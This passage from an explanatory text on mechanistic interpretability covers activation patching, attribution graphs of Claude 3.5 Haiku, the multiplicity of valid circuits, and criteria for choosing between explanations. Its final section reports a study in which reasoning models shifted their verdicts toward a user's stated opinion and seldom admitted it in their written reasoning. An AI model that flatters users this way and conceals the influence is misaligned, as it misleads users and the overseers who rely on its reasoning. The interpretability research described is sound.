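Lobet and Chiaromonte say that PiNets move the black box from the features to the coefficients. Network C is a simple example because its formula already has the right form, with coefficients of 1 for x₁ and 1 − x₁ for x₂. At (1, 1), the coefficients are 1 and 0, so the aligned attribution is (1, 0). For C′ it is (0, 1). These attributions show which sign supplied the score, while the (0.5, 0.5) from Integrated Gradients does not. But someone who saw only (1, 0) couldn't tell whether C never uses the second sign or didn't use it this time because the first was present. To find out, they would have to examine how the network calculates x₂'s coefficient.

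## How far studies of network internals supply an explanation

We can examine a coefficient in network C by reading one line of algebra. A language model has billions of weights and no such line, so researchers look for its internal steps by experiment, in work called mechanistic interpretability. Some of the resulting explanations of single verdicts are now detailed enough to judge by the six requirements that C met.

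### Copying activity between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching. Take a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. A language model should continue with "Mary". A second sentence swaps the two roles, so the right word is "John". The researcher runs the model on both sentences, then runs it on the first again while overwriting one component's activity with the activity it had on the second. If L is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the effect of component n is

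effect(n) = L(first sentence, with n copied from the second) − L(first sentence)

If L is normally 3 and falls to 1 after the copy, the effect is −2, so this component helps the model predict who should get the drink. L already includes a foil because it compares one word with another. The copied activity comes from a real run, so it is less artificial than a grey square on a photograph, though the rest of the model is still processing a different sentence.

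Patching locates the components that matter, but it doesn't reveal what they represent or how they work together.

### From Dallas to Austin

Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 try to supply the part of the explanation that saliency maps leave out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for diagramming the steps that lead to a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. A saliency map that highlighted "Dallas" and "capital" would be consistent with either explanation.

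The researchers went through four steps to draw what they call an attribution graph:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model. Between its attention layers, a transformer has layers of neurons that process each token separately. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", trained to reproduce the neurons' output while only a couple of hundred are active on a typical token.
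2. They corrected the substitute for this prompt. Wherever its output differed from the neurons' output, they added the difference as an "error node". They also froze the attention patterns at the values Haiku had used. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly Haiku's scores on this prompt.
3. They calculated what each active feature contributed to each later one. If a feature has activity a, and its connection to a later feature has weight w, it contributes a × w. The contributions that a feature receives add up to its total input.
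4. They dropped the nodes with little influence on the output, labelled the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and merged similar ones into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features raised the activity of "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

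The graph describes only the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They also took "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and switched them on in place of "Texas". Haiku answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

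| Requirement | The explanation of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Meanings | People assigned the labels, and the California swap supports the label "Texas". |
| Steps | Dallas to Texas to Austin, with no account of why attention moved the information as it did. |
| Active route | The route through Texas and the shortcut were both active. |
| Interventions | Suppression and swaps in Haiku, on whole groups of features at a time. |
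| Share left out | Unknown for the simplified diagram. |
| Foil | "Sacramento", which Haiku gives when California replaces Texas. |

In another of their cases, the foil is one a doctor might ask about. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of a biliary disorder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the graph for this case as evidence that Haiku took an "understanding-like" route to its answer, but notes that the graph only approximates the model.

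### How closely the substitute matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the approximation on an 18-layer model. Without the corrections for each prompt, their largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

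The corrections remove this gap for a given prompt, but they don't guarantee that the substitute reaches its answer in the same way as the original. To check that, the researchers switched off features one at a time. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect. They also made matching changes in the substitute and the original. One layer later, the directions of the two responses had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences then grew from layer to layer, so a short step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of steps.

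Some of the checks could not have failed, because the method holds the altered activity in place up to a chosen layer, and everything before that layer automatically agrees with the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they describe only a small part of what the model did.

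### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission in these graphs is how attention patterns form, because the method takes those patterns as given. Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to tokens after a "(B)", but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, which happened in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this omission makes the graphs essentially useless.

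Error nodes leave another gap, since nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When someone used garbled spelling to ask Haiku to write malware, it refused, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a verdict can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answered a question about Michael Jordan, we have to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed off. A graph of network C at (1, 1) would likewise omit the second sign's route and the fact that the first sign had shut it off. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known and an unknown person, another contrast between two inputs.

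The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku used one route for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The researchers at first labelled one feature "a sum ending in 5", when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They were able to correct the label because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list every medical question to run the same kind of test. Even in arithmetic, their predictions were imperfect. When they suppressed the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

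Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, describes later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. *ADAG* (2026) reports that the open model Llama 3.1 8B uses a very similar two-step route for capitals. It also replaces the manual grouping and labelling with software that sorts the graph into 64 clusters and describes each one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variations on a prompt, with different places or people, to help work out what features respond to. The study used Gemma-2-2B with about 2.5 million features, and it still froze attention.

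### Saliency arithmetic inside the network

Each contribution in an attribution graph is a feature's activity times the weight of its connection. This is gradient times input, applied to an internal feature instead of a pixel.

The same arithmetic can replace most of the work in activation patching. Full patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes:

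estimate(n) = (n in the second run − n in the first run) × ∂L/∂n

This is again gradient times input, with the second sentence as the baseline, and it fails where the slope poorly predicts the effect of larger changes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a coefficient from LRP.

Network A shows how the estimates can differ. Its score is min(1, s), where s is the internal sum x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), s is 2, which is above the cap, so the score is 1 and the slope is 0. For an activation function like this one, relevance patching uses the output divided by the input, which is 1/2 here. The table gives the change in score when s is copied from another run.

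| s copied from | Full patching | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), where s = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1), where s = 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Relevance patching is right about the first swap and wrong about the second, while attribution patching does the opposite.

On real models, relevance patching matched full patching much better than attribution patching did. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with full patching on 100 pairs of sentences about giving, in eight language models. For the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with full patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention layers.

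Unlike most heatmap values, each of these scores predicts the result of a specific experiment, which anyone with the model's weights can run. If a researcher uses the scores to find ten promising components and then patches those ten, the conclusion rests on the patching, and the scores only saved time. The researcher can still miss a component whose score is wrongly near zero, because they won't test it. Attribution patching would miss the sum in A this way.

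Even with full patching, the results depend on the choice of second sentence, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Patching one component at a time can also miss a cause if another component can take over its role.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation passes intervention tests, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit by running it without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

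They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs. On the four possible pairs of 0s and 1s, its activity is 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only activity above 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, testing each place by intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

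Some of this variety is harmless, because a network can contain two circuits that are each sufficient alone, just as either warning sign is enough for network A. Interventions in the intact network can show which was active on a given input. The 159 matches are more troubling because they had already passed intervention tests. XOR has only four cases, though, and a language model can be tested on far more. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

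Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that a search for the algorithm a network uses can find a match even when the network doesn't use that algorithm. The researcher translates the network's activity into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then swaps those coordinates with ones from another run, translates back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, roughly that the activity differs between inputs and can produce every output. A flexible enough translation can then recognise each input and return whatever activity gives the required output, so the translation carries out the algorithm rather than the network.

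Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random weights. On the task of choosing who receives the gift, their translations reached 100% agreement with an algorithm that the models could not have learned. The proof fails if only linear translations are allowed, but there is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a linear translation would miss it. They know of no principled compromise between linear and unrestricted translations. However, they found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so a match through a simple translation is still informative. The features in Anthropic's graphs are computed from the model's activity with a weighted sum and a threshold, which is far more restricted than the translations in the proof.

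Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large list. Researchers often judge them by how well a written description, or label, predicts when each feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings these scores were similar for trained models and for models with random weights. A readable feature may therefore reflect nothing the model learned, like a heatmap that looks the same after the model's weights are scrambled. Heap and colleagues recommend always including a random model for comparison. Their result weakens any explanation that relies on labels alone. It weakens the Texas case less, because there is no reason to expect a model with random weights to answer "Sacramento".

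### Choosing between explanations

One reply is that several explanations can be acceptable at once. Williams and colleagues apply this to "feature splitting", where one choice of settings yields a single feature and another yields several narrower ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Williams and colleagues would judge each way of dividing the network by how well it supports prediction and intervention. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose, so this reply does not reconcile those explanations.

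Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer criteria for such conflicts. They mention two research groups that studied the same task and published explanations with inconsistent mechanisms. Among explanations that meet their four conditions for being mechanistic, three further virtues matter most:

- Simplicity, which they would measure by the length of the explanation or of the shortest program that produces it, in preference to counting its parts.
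- Fruitfulness, or success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was made.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve it.

They express the last with a formula. If Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity, then E is hard to vary when it is at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E)

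Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, it scores −3 − 20 = −23. Adding an exception for one awkward case raises the probability to 1/4 but takes 5 more bits, so the score falls to −2 − 25 = −27 and the exception isn't worth adding.

Fruitfulness seems the most useful of the three for a single verdict. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so their prediction of "Sacramento" could have failed. Two readings of a neuron that match on all four XOR inputs might still differ on an input of 0.5 or on the effect of a new intervention. Simplicity is less decisive. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a rival explanation.

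### Verdicts after long reasoning

The cases so far each explain a single token. Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, so an attribution for the final word may point only to the model's last sentence, much as an attribution for "risky" might point to "seems". Whatever decided the verdict may have occurred hundreds of tokens earlier.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues studied how a user's stated opinion affects a model's verdict. They gave two small reasoning models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from DeepSeek, stories of personal conflict and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Half the prompts added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This remark lowered agreement with the community's judgements from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3%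 to 62.5% for DeepSeek. The models seldom mentioned it. A keyword search and manual check of 500 responses to prompts containing the remark found 4 acknowledgements from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

Two responses to the same story can differ in every sentence, which makes them hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore fed the model the same written response after each version of the prompt and compared its next-token probabilities at every position. Since the response was identical, any difference in those probabilities came from the remark.

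To find where the remark acted, they trained a small module to edit a middle layer's activity so that the model, given one prompt, would produce the probabilities it gives after the other. They used Integrated Gradients, with no edits as the baseline, to divide the effect among the edits at different positions. They checked the scores by removing edits one at a time, testing the five highest-scoring edits and five random ones for each response.

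| Predictor of an edit's effect | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Relevance patching | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The figures are median rank correlations with the measured effect. Relevance patching came close to full patching in GPT-2 Large but did worse here than measuring the size of the edit, so a method that passes the check on one task still needs checking on the next.

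The highest scores fell mostly on the words of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than on words that carried the argument. Im and colleagues then tested those positions in the original models, without the module, by patching in activity from the other version of the prompt. This removed 16.2% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random positions removed much less, so the high-scoring positions carry some of the remark's influence, but more than 80% of the difference remains unexplained.

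The patched positions also affected wording well before the answer. Without the remark's influence, Gemma was more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was in the wrong than that it would "choose", and more likely to describe the author's reaction to an apology as "guilt" than as "suspicious". An attribution for the final letter would miss these changes, although they may have helped determine that letter. The experiment does not trace how such a change in wording might lead to a different verdict. Im and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which tools that read a model's internal activity predicted its answers to a changed prompt no better than its written reasoning did.
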